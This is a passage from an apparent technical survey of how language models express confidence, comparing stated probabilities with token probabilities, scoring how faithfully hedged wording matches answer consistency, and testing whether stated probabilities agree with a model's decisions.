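| Words, greedy | 0.290 | 0.240 | 0.127 | 0.106 |
| Words, mean | 0.260 | 0.217 | 0.127 | 0.133 |

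For numbers, the mean was slightly better than greedy decoding throughout. The mean made more difference with words, where greedy decoding can return only five values, but it worsened calibration on multiplication and division. Lin and colleagues note that the choice matters more when the model has seen few examples. They also consider the mean "less in the spirit" of a stated probability, since calculating it requires the model's token probabilities as well as its text. A user who sees only the text can only approximate the mean, by asking repeatedly and averaging the replies.

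A newer version appears in Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Their program takes the point where the model has written "0." and reads the probabilities of the ten digits that could come next. After rescaling these to add up to 1, it calculates

c = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

The added 0.05 places each digit in the middle of its range, since a first digit of 9 could begin anything from 0.90 to 0.99. In the example above, the result is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.74 instead of 0.69. Wang and colleagues call this method "token probability", referring to the tokens that express the confidence, not the answer.

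They tested the expected digit on Qwen3-8B after training with RLCR, whose reward combines correctness with the Brier score. On eight mathematics benchmarks, the expected digit had an AUROC of 0.836, against 0.824 for the number the model wrote. Its ECE was slightly worse, at 0.150 against 0.145, and the Brier score barely changed. The two readings probably agree so well because, as Wang and colleagues found, the model's probabilities over confidence tokens stayed concentrated throughout training.

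Models also gave the same few numbers across different questions. Before any confidence training, three open models, including Qwen3-8B, gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their replies, and their confidence in wrong answers also clustered at high values. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's three most common confidence values still appeared in 68% of its replies on the mathematics benchmarks.

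### How well stated numbers score

Larger commercial models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* uses 200 questions that its first author wrote and kept private so that no model could have trained on them. Some involve spatial puzzles or exact calculation, others ask for a particular word in a well-known book, and the rest ask about things meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a certain Madrid kiosk on a certain day. Each question has four options, so a responder that guesses at random and always states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

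Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest scores of the 15 models, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 on the low reasoning setting to 0.117 on the standard one, but was slightly worse on the high one, at 0.121.

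The paper treats the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but the score also rewards correct answers. Opus 4.6, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe as the best calibrated, was underconfident on all four kinds of question. On the unknowable questions, strong models gave 25% as their confidence but guessed right considerably more often. Perhaps some of the wrong options were easier to rule out than the models' stated confidence implied.

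### Stated and token probabilities compared

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether a stated probability is better than the token probability of the answer. Lin and colleagues found evidence for both sides in 2022. On questions with several right answers, GPT-3's stated probabilities had a Brier score of 0.220 and its token probabilities 0.374, where lower is better. On multiplication and division, the stated probabilities scored 0.155 and the token probabilities 0.104. Token probabilities did worse on the first set because a model that knows many primes below 100 may give each one a low probability, even though whichever it names will be right.

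Kim and Kang summarise three later studies. Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated probabilities better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that agreement among sampled answers did better than stated confidence. Ni and colleagues (2024) found token probabilities better on less common questions. The studies didn't all compare the same two signals, so their findings don't strictly contradict each other, but they don't show which signal is best in general. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) argues that token probabilities have a theoretical advantage because they give direct access to the model's learned distribution.

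Kim and Kang tested how much such comparisons depend on how researchers measure the token probability. Each of their five models answered each question once, with greedy decoding, and stated a probability in the same reply. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated probability and the verdict on the answer fixed, and varied only the text that came before the answer when they measured its token probability. They used the geometric mean of the token probabilities to avoid penalising long answers.

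In the bare context, the user's message is the question followed by "Answer:", and the model's reply begins with the answer. In the second context, the user's message is only the question, and the reply begins with "Answer:". In the third, where the model had actually produced the answer, the user's message asks for a best guess and a probability, and the reply begins with "Guess:". The four datasets gave 20 combinations of model and dataset. The averages were as follows.

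| Signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability, bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability, reply begins "Answer:" | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token probability, original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Measured by AUROC, stated probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities do after the bare question, but worse than token probabilities do after the original prompt.

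The ECE column looks stable only because large changes in opposite directions cancel out. For each combination, Kim and Kang calculated the gap between the ECE of the stated probability and that of the token probability. This gap averaged 0.304 in size with the bare question, and switching to the original prompt shifted it by 0.287 on average. The switch changed which signal had the better ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations, and the statistical intervals supported all 8 reversals. For AUROC, the average gap was 0.145 and the average shift was 0.189, with 8 well-supported reversals and 5 more that could be noise.

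The reversals under ECE occur because the token probability rises so much, from about 0.15 after the bare question to about 0.73 after the original prompt. Suppose for simplicity that a model attaches the same confidence to every answer, so that its ECE is the distance between that confidence and its accuracy. Suppose also that its stated confidence is always 0.85.

| Share right | Stated, 0.85 | Token, bare question, 0.15 | Token, original prompt, 0.73 |
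|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

When the model is right 60% of the time, the stated probability is better than the token probability in one context and worse in the other. When the model is right 30% of the time, the token probability is better in both contexts but looks much better after the bare question. Kim and Kang's data fit this pattern. Token probabilities were better calibrated after the original prompt in 8 of the 10 combinations where accuracy was above one half, and in none where it was below.

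This can't explain the AUROC results, which depend only on the order of the answers. In all 20 combinations, the token probability ranked the answers better after the original prompt, so the context changed their order.

Most of the change came from the instructions rather than the request for a probability. Moving "Answer:" from the user's message to the reply hardly affected the AUROC gap. Adding an instruction to give only a short guess changed the gap from 0.153 in favour of stated probabilities to 0.019 in favour of token probabilities. The full original prompt then moved it to 0.055. No well-supported reversals occurred between the short-guess prompt and the original one, so a researcher who used only prompts that ask for a short answer would see a much steadier comparison.

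Counting an answer as right only if it exactly matched the reference also changed the ECE gap, by 0.181 after the bare question but by only 0.005 after the original prompt.

The shift also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters. It was weaker in base models. No reversals occurred under AUROC when the models chose among lettered options. Kim and Kang didn't test closed models, long answers or reasoning before the answer.

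These results show that which signal is better depends on the prompt, the marking rule and the metric. Tian et al., Xiong et al. and Ni et al. may each be right about the conditions they tested. The theoretical argument for token probabilities is also weaker than it looks, because a model's distribution changes with the prompt and no prompt gives a neutral one. Kim and Kang recommend choosing the context to suit the use. A program that decides whether to show a model's answer should use the token probability under the prompt that produced the answer. In that setting, token probabilities had a modest advantage over stated ones on both averages.

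### What a stated number draws on

A model might work out its confidence only when the prompt asks for it, or it might already have evaluated the answer by then. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested which of these happens in Gemma 3 27B. For most of their experiments, they gave the model a trivia question and the answer it had previously generated, followed by a line break and, later, a colon after which it had to state its confidence. A language model's internal activity at one token can't depend on later tokens. So if the activity at the line break already determines the confidence, the evaluation must come from the question and answer rather than from the final request.

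Kumaran and colleagues found the direction in the model's activity that separates high-confidence cases from low-confidence ones. Adding activity in that direction at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered the confidence. The effect was greatest in layers 21 to 25. At the colon, the effect was greatest in layers 30 to 35, and at the token just after the line break there was no effect. They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a different question. When the replacement came from a low-confidence case, the model stated less confidence in its answer, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed.

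This is good evidence that the model evaluates its answer as it produces it, stores the result and later retrieves it. The stored activity also explained a substantial part of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. A stated number can therefore differ from the token probability without being arbitrary. After the experimenters scrambled the answer, restoring the activity at the line break only partly repaired the confidence, so the evidence doesn't rule out that the model also forms its confidence in other ways. The main experiments also used verbal categories and prevented the model from reasoning in writing.

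A stored evaluation can still be a poor guide to accuracy. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained two probes on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and the other predicted the confidence it would state. Both worked, and in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's output correlated at 0.80 with measured accuracy. But the two probes used nearly perpendicular directions in the model's activity. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

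Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but fails to use it when it states a number. The first claim is well supported. The angle alone doesn't establish the second, because perpendicular directions can carry related information. For example, a chart of people's height and weight has perpendicular axes, yet taller people tend to be heavier. The poor match between the stated numbers and the model's accuracy is better evidence for the second claim.

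They also compared prompts that asked only for a confidence rating with prompts that asked for a rating and a solution. Here they found the directions for confidence and accuracy by comparing high and low cases. The similarity between the two directions was as high as 0.26 with the first prompt and as low as −0.63 with the second. They call this "reasoning contamination", but the experiment doesn't show that reasoning caused the change, because the prompt asked for the rating first and they recorded the activity before the model had written any reasoning. The request for a solution may be enough to cause the change.

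To correct the stated numbers, Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe's estimate as a target for each question, then pushed the model's activity along the confidence direction far enough that its average stated number should match the target. On competition mathematics, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. The better numbers come from the probe, so a program could display the probe's estimate instead. The steered report agrees with what the model's activity reveals about its accuracy, but steering overrides the state that would otherwise have produced the number.

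Other experiments suggest that the evaluation may depend on an answer's familiarity as well as its correctness. Kim and Kang supplied answers and had their models state only a probability. The probability was 0.114 higher for the standard form of a correct answer than for an accepted alternative, such as another spelling of a name. It was only 0.056 higher for the standard form than for another model's plausible wrong answer. The wrong answer got a higher probability in 22% of these pairs and the same probability in 46%. On questions they had got wrong, the models were also slightly more confident in their own mistakes than in another model's. Familiarity could explain all these results, since the standard form was usually the one the models themselves would have written.

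A stated number could also reflect how hard a question looks in general. Lin and colleagues checked this with a simple statistical model that used only features such as the number of digits and the type of operation. On multiplication and division, its Brier score was 0.177, clearly worse than the 0.127 for GPT-3's stated words. On questions with several right answers, the scores were almost equal (0.297 and 0.290). Kadavath and colleagues tested the same possibility by training P(IK) on two similarly capable models with different training data. Each model predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, so the estimates reflected at least some information specific to the model.

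### Teaching a model its own sampling record

If repeated sampling reveals uncertainty that a single stated number misses, a developer could train the model to state that uncertainty. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tried this with Gemma 3 4B, which stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, while a probe of its activity reached 0.805.

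Cacioli drew ten answers to each of 2,000 questions at temperature 0.7 and counted the correct ones. The model was to learn to state a confidence based on this count, from 5% for no correct answers to 95% for ten. His preregistered plan used only questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn false answers. The plan failed, with AUROC falling to 0.509 and accuracy falling from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed the questions the model usually got wrong, and with them nearly every example of low confidence, so the model could fit the remaining examples by always writing "95%".

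Training on all 2,000 questions raised AUROC to 0.774. A control trained with the same confidence targets shuffled among the questions stayed at 0.501, so the model had learned more than the answer format. But it almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22.3% of the time when it stated 5% and 77.1% of the time when it stated 95%, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy was again about 50%. Cacioli presents the repair as exploratory because he devised it after seeing the first result.

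The training targets count correct answers rather than agreement between answers, although the paper's title mentions self-consistency. If a model gives the same misprinted year ten times, its agreement is perfect but its target is 5%. Training on these targets aims for calibration, and can move the stated number away from the answer distribution. The ten-answer count had an AUROC of 0.999 because calculating it requires knowing the correct answer, so it is unavailable for new questions whose answers are unknown.

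Wang and colleagues compared three training targets. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems to state the share of its sampled replies that resembled the current one, the share that were correct, or the average of the share correct and the current reply's score (1 if correct, 0 if not).

| Target | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of similar replies | 0.577 | 0.394 |
| Share of correct replies | 0.735 | 0.192 |
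| Average of correct share and own correctness | 0.797 | 0.177 |

Agreement did worst, but this wasn't a fair test of it. The agreement version was trained only on correct replies, following an earlier method. Its strict standard for similarity also gave 22% of those replies a target of 0.1 or less, which trained the model to give correct answers low probabilities.

Their full method, CalibSFT, uses the averaged target and also addresses the problem that left Cacioli's model with two values. Of their original targets, 61% were exactly 0 or 1, because the model solved many problems every time or never. They therefore trained on equal numbers of replies for each target value. This cut the share of extreme stated values from 76% to 14% and reduced ECE from 0.164 to 0.142, although AUROC fell from 0.817 to 0.799. When they then applied RLCR, ECE was 0.086 on the mathematics benchmarks, compared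 with 0.145 for RLCR alone, and 0.182 on eight benchmarks in other subjects, compared with 0.312.

### Forecasts and combined probabilities

Stated probabilities work particularly well for questions about future events. Suppose a user asks whether a theatre will stage the composer's opera before July, and the model's credence is 0.70. A plain "yes" would hide the model's uncertainty. If the model states 0.70 instead, the user can calculate the Brier score for that forecast once July arrives.

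A program can also ask several times and combine the numbers. If five runs state 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, their mean is 0.7. Write q₁ to qₙ for the stated numbers, q̄ for their mean and a for the outcome. Then

average of (qᵢ − a)² = (q̄ − a)² + average of (qᵢ − q̄)²

The last term is the variance of the stated numbers, here 0.02. If the theatre stages the opera, the five numbers have an average penalty of 0.11 and their mean has a penalty of 0.09. If it doesn't, the penalties are 0.51 and 0.49. The mean's penalty is 0.02 lower in both cases. Averaging can't correct an error that all the runs share, and the best single run may still have a lower penalty than the mean.

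Another way to combine the numbers is to average the logarithms of their odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), and convert the average back to a probability. This gives 0.72, because extreme numbers have more influence under this method. A single run that produced 0.999 would raise the result much more than it would raise an ordinary mean.

When the runs give different answers as well as different probabilities, the program has to combine both. Wang and colleagues took a majority vote, usually over four replies, and then averaged the stated probabilities of the replies that gave the winning answer. For the RLCR model on mathematics, this raised accuracy from 65.3% to 70.9% and AUROC from 0.824 to 0.854, and improved the Brier score from 0.144 to 0.131. ECE worsened from 0.145 to 0.176, possibly because the vote made the answers more accurate without raising the stated probabilities. The rule also ignores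 replies that lost the vote. If three replies give 1958 at 0.6 and a fourth gives 1961 at 0.9, the program reports 1958 at 0.6, as it would if all four had given 1958 at 0.6.

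## Hedged answers and summaries of possible answers

People seldom state their confidence as a number. Someone who half remembers the composer's birth year is more likely to say "I think he was born in 1958, but I'm not sure" or "1958, or possibly 1961". A language model can likewise hedge a single answer, as in the first reply, or summarise several possible answers, as in the second.

Hedging lets a model give correct answers that it would withhold if it declined every doubtful question. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a model that is wrong on 25% of questions and has a well-calibrated confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5% by declining doubtful questions, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. It could give all its correct answers if it hedged the doubtful ones instead,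 but the hedges would have to vary with its confidence.

### Scoring the wording of an answer

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compare how sure an answer sounds with how consistently the model gives it. How sure it sounds is its decisiveness, the probability that a reader would give the statement on the basis of the reply's wording alone. For consistency, they draw 20 more answers to the same question and count those that contradict the first:

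confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers) / 20

This treats answer frequency as confidence, which Wagner and Abend reject. The faithfulness of a reply with one statement is then

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

If a reply makes several statements, the gaps are averaged first. A second language model extracts the statements, rates their decisiveness and looks for contradictions.

Suppose 8 of the 20 answers about the composer give 1958, so the confidence in 1958 is 0.40. "He was born in 1958" has a decisiveness of 1 and a faithfulness of 0.40. If a reader takes "I think he was born in 1958, but I'm not sure" to mean even odds, that reply has a faithfulness of 0.90. A vaguer answer can also raise faithfulness. "He was born between 1958 and 1965" contradicts only the answers that give 1971, so its confidence is about 0.85, and the model can state it firmly with little loss of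 faithfulness.

The faithfulness of unhedged answers depends on the decoding rule. Greedy decoding always returns 1958 and has a faithfulness of 0.40. Plain sampling sometimes returns 1971 just as firmly, with a faithfulness of 0.15, and averages 0.285 over the four years.

A simple average of faithfulness over many questions would favour confident models. If a model never hedges, its average faithfulness equals its average confidence, so one that is nearly always confident would look faithful without conveying any doubt. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten bins by confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and then average the bins with equal weight. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), which has a perfect score of 1.

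They give 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording ignores its confidence, whether it is always decisive or hedges at random. That is right for a model that is always decisive, but not in general. If every answer has the same decisiveness d and confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the score is

cMFG = 0.5 + d(1 − d)

A model that always sounds 50% sure would therefore score 0.75, although its hedges carry no information. A model that picks its decisiveness uniformly at random would score about 0.67. A score of 0.7 is thus weak evidence that a model's hedges follow its confidence, unless its decisiveness also rises and falls with its confidence.

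### Asking for hedges

The 2024 study tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with greedy decoding. When asked for a short answer, none of them hedged, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. An instruction to hedge uncertain answers raised Gemini Ultra to 0.70 on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure people and works. Adding worked examples to that instruction lowered its score to 0.53, while GPT-4 reached 0.63 with the examples. Even for the best combinations, decisiveness was only weakly correlated with confidence, because the models hedged some answers they gave consistently and firmly stated some they gave inconsistently.

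*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and 10 datasets. The models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without a request to hedge, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple prompts for each dataset. Methods designed to match confidence to accuracy did not reliably help. One, which has the model recall facts and reflect before giving its confidence, lowered four models' scores from 0.51–0.62 to 0.17–0.29.

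cMFG scores below 0.5 are odd, because wording unrelated to confidence can't score that low if confidence is spread evenly. Such a score means either that the model hedges more when it is more confident or that its confidence values are bunched at the low end, leaving other bins empty. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a variant, cMFG\*, to deal with uneven confidence. This variant puts equal numbers of answers in each bin, weights the bins by their width, and covers only the range of confidence that the model uses.

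Liu and colleagues also report taking the answers for their confidence estimates from a beam search. An ordinary beam search lists each distinct string once, however probable it is. If the composer's four years were the only possible replies, each year would appear once and get a confidence of 0.25. The paper's scores may therefore compare the wording with something other than the model's answer distribution.

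The MetaFaith method has one language model write instructions for another. The most effective instructions described the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and included examples of hedging phrases. On PopQA, they raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75 and Llama-3.1-70B's from 0.53 to about 0.73. Instructions with the hedging phrases but no mention of self-awareness reached 0.68 or 0.69 with both models. Much of the gain may therefore come from hedging more, which raises the score of a model that used to sound certain even if it doesn't choose the right answers to hedge. Human judges did prefer the MetaFaith replies to those from a simple request to hedge, with a win rate of 83%.

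Yona, Geva and Matias report that by 2026 leading models typically scored between 0.5 and 0.7, and conclude that the models' wording is only weakly aligned with their confidence. That range is below the 0.75 that a model could get by sounding 50% sure of everything.

### Training a model on its own hedged samples

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) changed the model instead of the prompt. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, builds its training data from the model's own answers. They drew ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions by plain sampling, and measured the confidence of each answer as the share of the other nine that didn't contradict it. They chose a hedge to match that confidence from a table based on studies of how people read such words, and had another model work the hedge into the answer. Finally,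 they trained the original model to reproduce the hedged answers.

Nobody has to know which answers are correct. Every sampled answer stays in the training data, including the unpopular ones, so a model that learned the data perfectly would still give each answer as often as before. The table below applies these hedges to the composer, assuming that the hedge comes after the year and that the model has learned them perfectly. The last three columns show how often each reply would appear.

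| Year | Confidence | Hedge | Greedy | Plain sampling | Top-p, p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 0.40 | somewhat doubtful | 100% | 40% | 47% |
| 1961 | 0.25 | unlikely | 0% | 25% | 29% |
| 1965 | 0.20 | almost impossible | 0% | 20% | 24% |
| 1971 | 0.15 | almost impossible | 0% | 15% | 0% |

Each year has its own hedge, whichever decoding rule selects the year. The measured scores are consistent with this. For OLMo2 13B on PopQA questions held out from training, cMFG was 0.78 with greedy decoding, 0.76 with plain sampling and 0.80 with top-p sampling at p = 0.7. Before training, it was 0.52 with greedy decoding. Once a model has learned to hedge each answer separately, the decoding rule seems to have little effect on how honestly an answer is worded, at least for this model and dataset.

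The decoding rule still determines which answer the user sees, and cMFG can't detect a bad choice because it gives every level of confidence equal weight. A likely answer stated firmly and an unlikely answer stated with suitable doubt can both be perfectly faithful. Word order can also affect the choice. Many of the trained model's replies begin with the hedge, as in "It is unlikely that...", so greedy decoding commits to a hedge before it reaches the answer. Suppose 1958 had a probability of 0.40 and six other years had 0.10 each. The table assigns "impossible" to all six, so that hedge has a total probability of 0.60. Greedy decoding would write "It is impossible that he was born in" and then name one of the six, even though 1958 is four times as probable as any of them.

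The score of 0.78 suggests that training taught the model something about its own consistency. If it had used the same hedges in the same proportions without regard to its confidence, it would have scored about 0.63 (taking each hedge at the middle of its range). The 0.75 available for uniform hedging is a less suitable baseline, because this model's hedges were far from uniform. Eikema and colleagues also trained a version that reports a number, which scored 0.81. Most of its numbers fell in the middle of the scale, where uninformative reports do well, and the same calculation gives it a baseline of about 0.70. The words beat their baseline by about 0.15 and the numbers by about 0.11, so by this comparison the words were at least as informative.

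The gains carried over to two other question sets, with scores of 0.76 and 0.77. Accuracy fell from 23.6% to 21.9% on PopQA, from 44.7% to 41.4% on Natural Questions and from 66.1% to 65.7% on TriviaQA. Adding a fixed sentence such as "It is likely." after the answer worked less well, scoring 0.73 on PopQA.

The hedges can be strange. On PopQA, 54% of the model's greedy answers came with "impossible" or "almost impossible". A person who thought it impossible that someone had directed a film would not name them as the director. An answer that comes up in one draw out of ten is improbable but may still be the best guess available, and a reader can't tell that from the hedge.

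The training also doesn't correct mistaken beliefs. In the case of the copied misprint, the model would learn to state the wrong year with certainty. Yona, Geva and Matias note that the hedges in the training data describe the model as it was when it produced the samples, so they can become outdated as the model changes. They also note that the model might learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions an obscure name. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) pursues the same goal with rewards instead of fixed examples.

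### What readers make of "probably"

A faithful hedge still depends on the reader interpreting it as the writer meant it. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed 94 people in the United States sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how likely the person in each sentence thought the event was, in steps of five percentage points. The study covered 14 expressions of uncertainty and used statements that participants couldn't check, to minimize the influence of their own opinions.

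As a group, people ranked the expressions consistently, but individuals varied a good deal in the numbers they gave. The most popular number for each expression matched only 27.6% of the responses on average, and a typical person's average reading of an expression was about 9 percentage points from the group's. The table that Eikema and colleagues used puts every confidence above 0.3 and up to 0.4 under "somewhat doubtful", so a reader who knew the table could recover the number to within 5 percentage points. The reader's interpretation therefore usually adds more error than the choice of phrase does.

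Unlike numbers, phrases can also steer the reader's attention. Belem and colleagues note that some expressions draw attention to the event happening and others to its not happening. "There is some chance he was born in 1958" and "It is doubtful that he was born in 1958" could both express a probability of 0.40, but the first encourages the reader to consider the year and the second to dismiss it. How readers interpret a phrase also depends on how serious the event is and what they think of the speaker.

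Seven of the ten language models in the study agreed with the group's readings better than the average individual did. But the models had trouble separating the speaker's belief from their own. When the statements were general knowledge, the six best models rated the same expressions 7 points lower on average for false statements than for true ones. The gap was far larger for some expressions, reaching 49.5 points for "possible". It was much smaller for people. In one example from June 2024, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages in which scientists called a finding "probable". Its headlines presented the finding that human activity causes climate change as a firm conclusion, but the finding about vaccines and autism as a possible link.

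This matters for cMFG, which uses a language model to rate decisiveness. If the judge believes an answer is false, it may rate the wording as less decisive than a human reader would. Newer judges may do better, but the ratings remain approximate. Liu and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of hedging phrases. Their best combination of judge and instructions reached a correlation of 0.665, while the set-up from the 2024 study reached only 0.210, although that study's own check had found broad agreement with human readings.

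### Summarising several answers

A hedge covers only one answer, even if the reader understands it perfectly. A reader who learns that 1958 has a probability of 0.40 still doesn't know whether the remaining 0.60 is on one other year or spread over thirty. A summary such as "Most likely 1958, but 1961 and 1965 are also plausible, and 1971 is possible" conveys more of the answer distribution.

The SelfReflect metric measures how much of the distribution a summary preserves. A second model predicts the words of further answers drawn from the first model, once after reading the summary and once after reading a set of sampled answers. If the summary has kept all the relevant information, the two sets of predictions should be the same. The score is the Wasserstein distance between them, so lower is better.

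Given the sampled answers about the composer, the second model would assign 1958 a probability of about 40%. Given only the summary "1958", it would assign that year a probability of nearly 100%, so about 60% of the probability would have to move to make the two predictions match. The fuller summary would produce a much closer match. A summary can score well even if every year in it is wrong, because it is scored against the answers the first model would give.

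SelfReflect rated good summaries above ones with altered facts in 98.8% of test cases. It also rated good summaries above accurate ones that left out some possibilities or details in 93.2% of cases, while a language model asked to judge the same pairs did so in only 47.3%. On 200 trivia questions, its rankings agreed with the majority of five human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with each other (0.69 versus 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, it doesn't penalise length, so a summary made by pasting fifty sampled answers together would probably score very well.

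The metric's developers used it to compare several kinds of reply from 16 tuned models on 3,000 factual questions. The scores below are multiplied by 1,000.

| Reply | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer only | 91 | 94 | 100 |
| Summary on request | 94 | 98 | 113 |
| Reasoning, then summary | 96 | 104 | 120 |
| Summary of 10 sampled answers | 85 | 89 | 97 |
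| Summary of 20 sampled answers | 84 | 88 | 96 |

These models did worse when asked directly for a summary of the possible answers than when they gave only their greedy answer. A few smaller models improved on the greedy answer, but by no more than 2 points. The greedy answer is hard to beat because the models often have only one answer to report. Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer in every draw on 50% of the questions, and Gemma 3 27B did so on 71%.

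The summaries' main fault was listing alternatives that the model would not give. Qwen2.5 72B's reasoned summaries mentioned several answers on about 67% of the questions where its samples all agreed and 85% of those where they differed. A user who saw several options in a summary would therefore learn little about whether the model was undecided.

The same models wrote much better summaries when the prompt included ten or twenty of their own sampled answers. On a subset of the questions, Qwen2.5 72B's summaries of its own samples scored 88 (lower is better), slightly better than the 90 for summaries that people wrote from the same kind of samples. The models can evidently describe a distribution when samples from it are in the prompt, but they fail when they have to work out what they would have said.

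Training has not yet fixed this. After Qwen3 8B was trained on 10,000 summaries based on samples, its scores improved on the training questions but not on new ones. The gains from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning did carry over to new questions, perhaps because hedging only requires the model to judge the answer it is giving, while summarizing also requires it to find the alternatives and weigh them against each other.

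Long reasoning might replace the separate draws, since a model can consider several answers before settling on one. Podolak and Verma, in *Read Your Own Mind*, found that DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it stated its confidence straight after answering. Forcing it to reason at length before the final answer made its stated confidence much more useful, even on simple factual questions. But in the SelfReflect tests, four reasoning models wrote summaries that were no better than their greedy answers. The two results are compatible, because reasoning could show that an answer is uncertain without accurately showing which other answers the model would give.

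For now, sampling several answers and summarising them is the more dependable method, and it need not be slow. In the SelfReflect tests, greedy answers took 1.6 seconds on average and summaries of ten samples took 3.7 seconds. The summaries were about 175 characters long, compared with 105 for the greedy answers. They also mentioned the correct answer more often. For Qwen2.5 72B on Natural Questions, it appeared in 76.0% of the summaries and 71.3% of the greedy answers.

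## Whether stated probabilities match the model's decisions

Suppose a model states a probability of 0.40 that the composer was born in 1958, and someone offers it two bets. The first wins 2 points if he was born that year and loses 1 point otherwise, so it is worth 0.40 × 2 − 0.60 × 1 = 0.20 points on average, and a model that maximizes its expected points should accept it. The second wins only 1 point and also loses 1 point otherwise, so it is worth −0.20 points on average, and the model should decline it. If the model accepts both, it isn't acting on a belief of 0.40.

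This test doesn't assume that how often a model gives an answer is its degree of belief in it. A model that always gives its top answer should still accept the second bet only if its credence is above 0.50, so its decisions under different payoffs can show differences in confidence that can't be seen by sampling its answer repeatedly.

It is hard to check a model's stated probabilities against its decisions because nobody knows what the model values. It might decline a good bet because its training discouraged gambling. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for conditions that an honest report should meet whatever the model's preferences are.

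### Two conditions that need no payoffs

In their tests, the model gives a probability in one conversation and makes a decision about the same case in another, so it can't adjust its decision to fit a number it has just written.

The first condition is that, among cases with the same stated probability, the model's decision should not help us predict the truth. Suppose a model states a 0.30 probability of disease for each of 200 patients, 60 of whom are ill, and in the separate conversations it recommends treatment for 80 of them. If 24 of those 80 patients and 36 of the other 120 are ill, the rate is 30% in both groups and the condition is met. If instead 40 of the 80 and 20 of the 120 are ill, the rates are 50% and 17%, and the condition is not met. The model's decisions then depend on information about the patients that its stated probability left out.

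This condition concerns faithfulness rather than calibration. A stated 0.30 would still pass if only 10% of each group were ill, even though it would be far too high. Rounding alone can cause a failure. If a model writes "0.30" for credences of both 0.26 and 0.34 but treats more of the second group, its decisions reflect a difference that its stated probabilities omit.

The second condition is that decisions should shift steadily as the stated probability rises. With two options, this means the share of patients the model treats should never fall. A third option complicates the condition. Suppose the model can diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer, and chooses as follows.

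| Stated probability | Rule out | Defer | Diagnose | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| High | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Deferral rises and then falls, which is reasonable. Yamin and colleagues therefore give each action *a* a value d(a), which is its utility if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is well. They require the index

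Σ q(a) d(a)

to rise with the stated probability, where q(a) is the share of cases in which the model takes that action. The table uses values of 0 for ruling out, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing. Since the real values are unknown, a program searches for the set between 0 and 1 that makes the smallest step in the index as large as possible. Here that step is 0.4. A negative result means that no set of values makes the choices consistent with the stated probabilities.

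Both conditions follow from a loose definition of rationality. A near-rational agent picks its choice probabilities to maximise

Σ q(a) U(a) − C(q)

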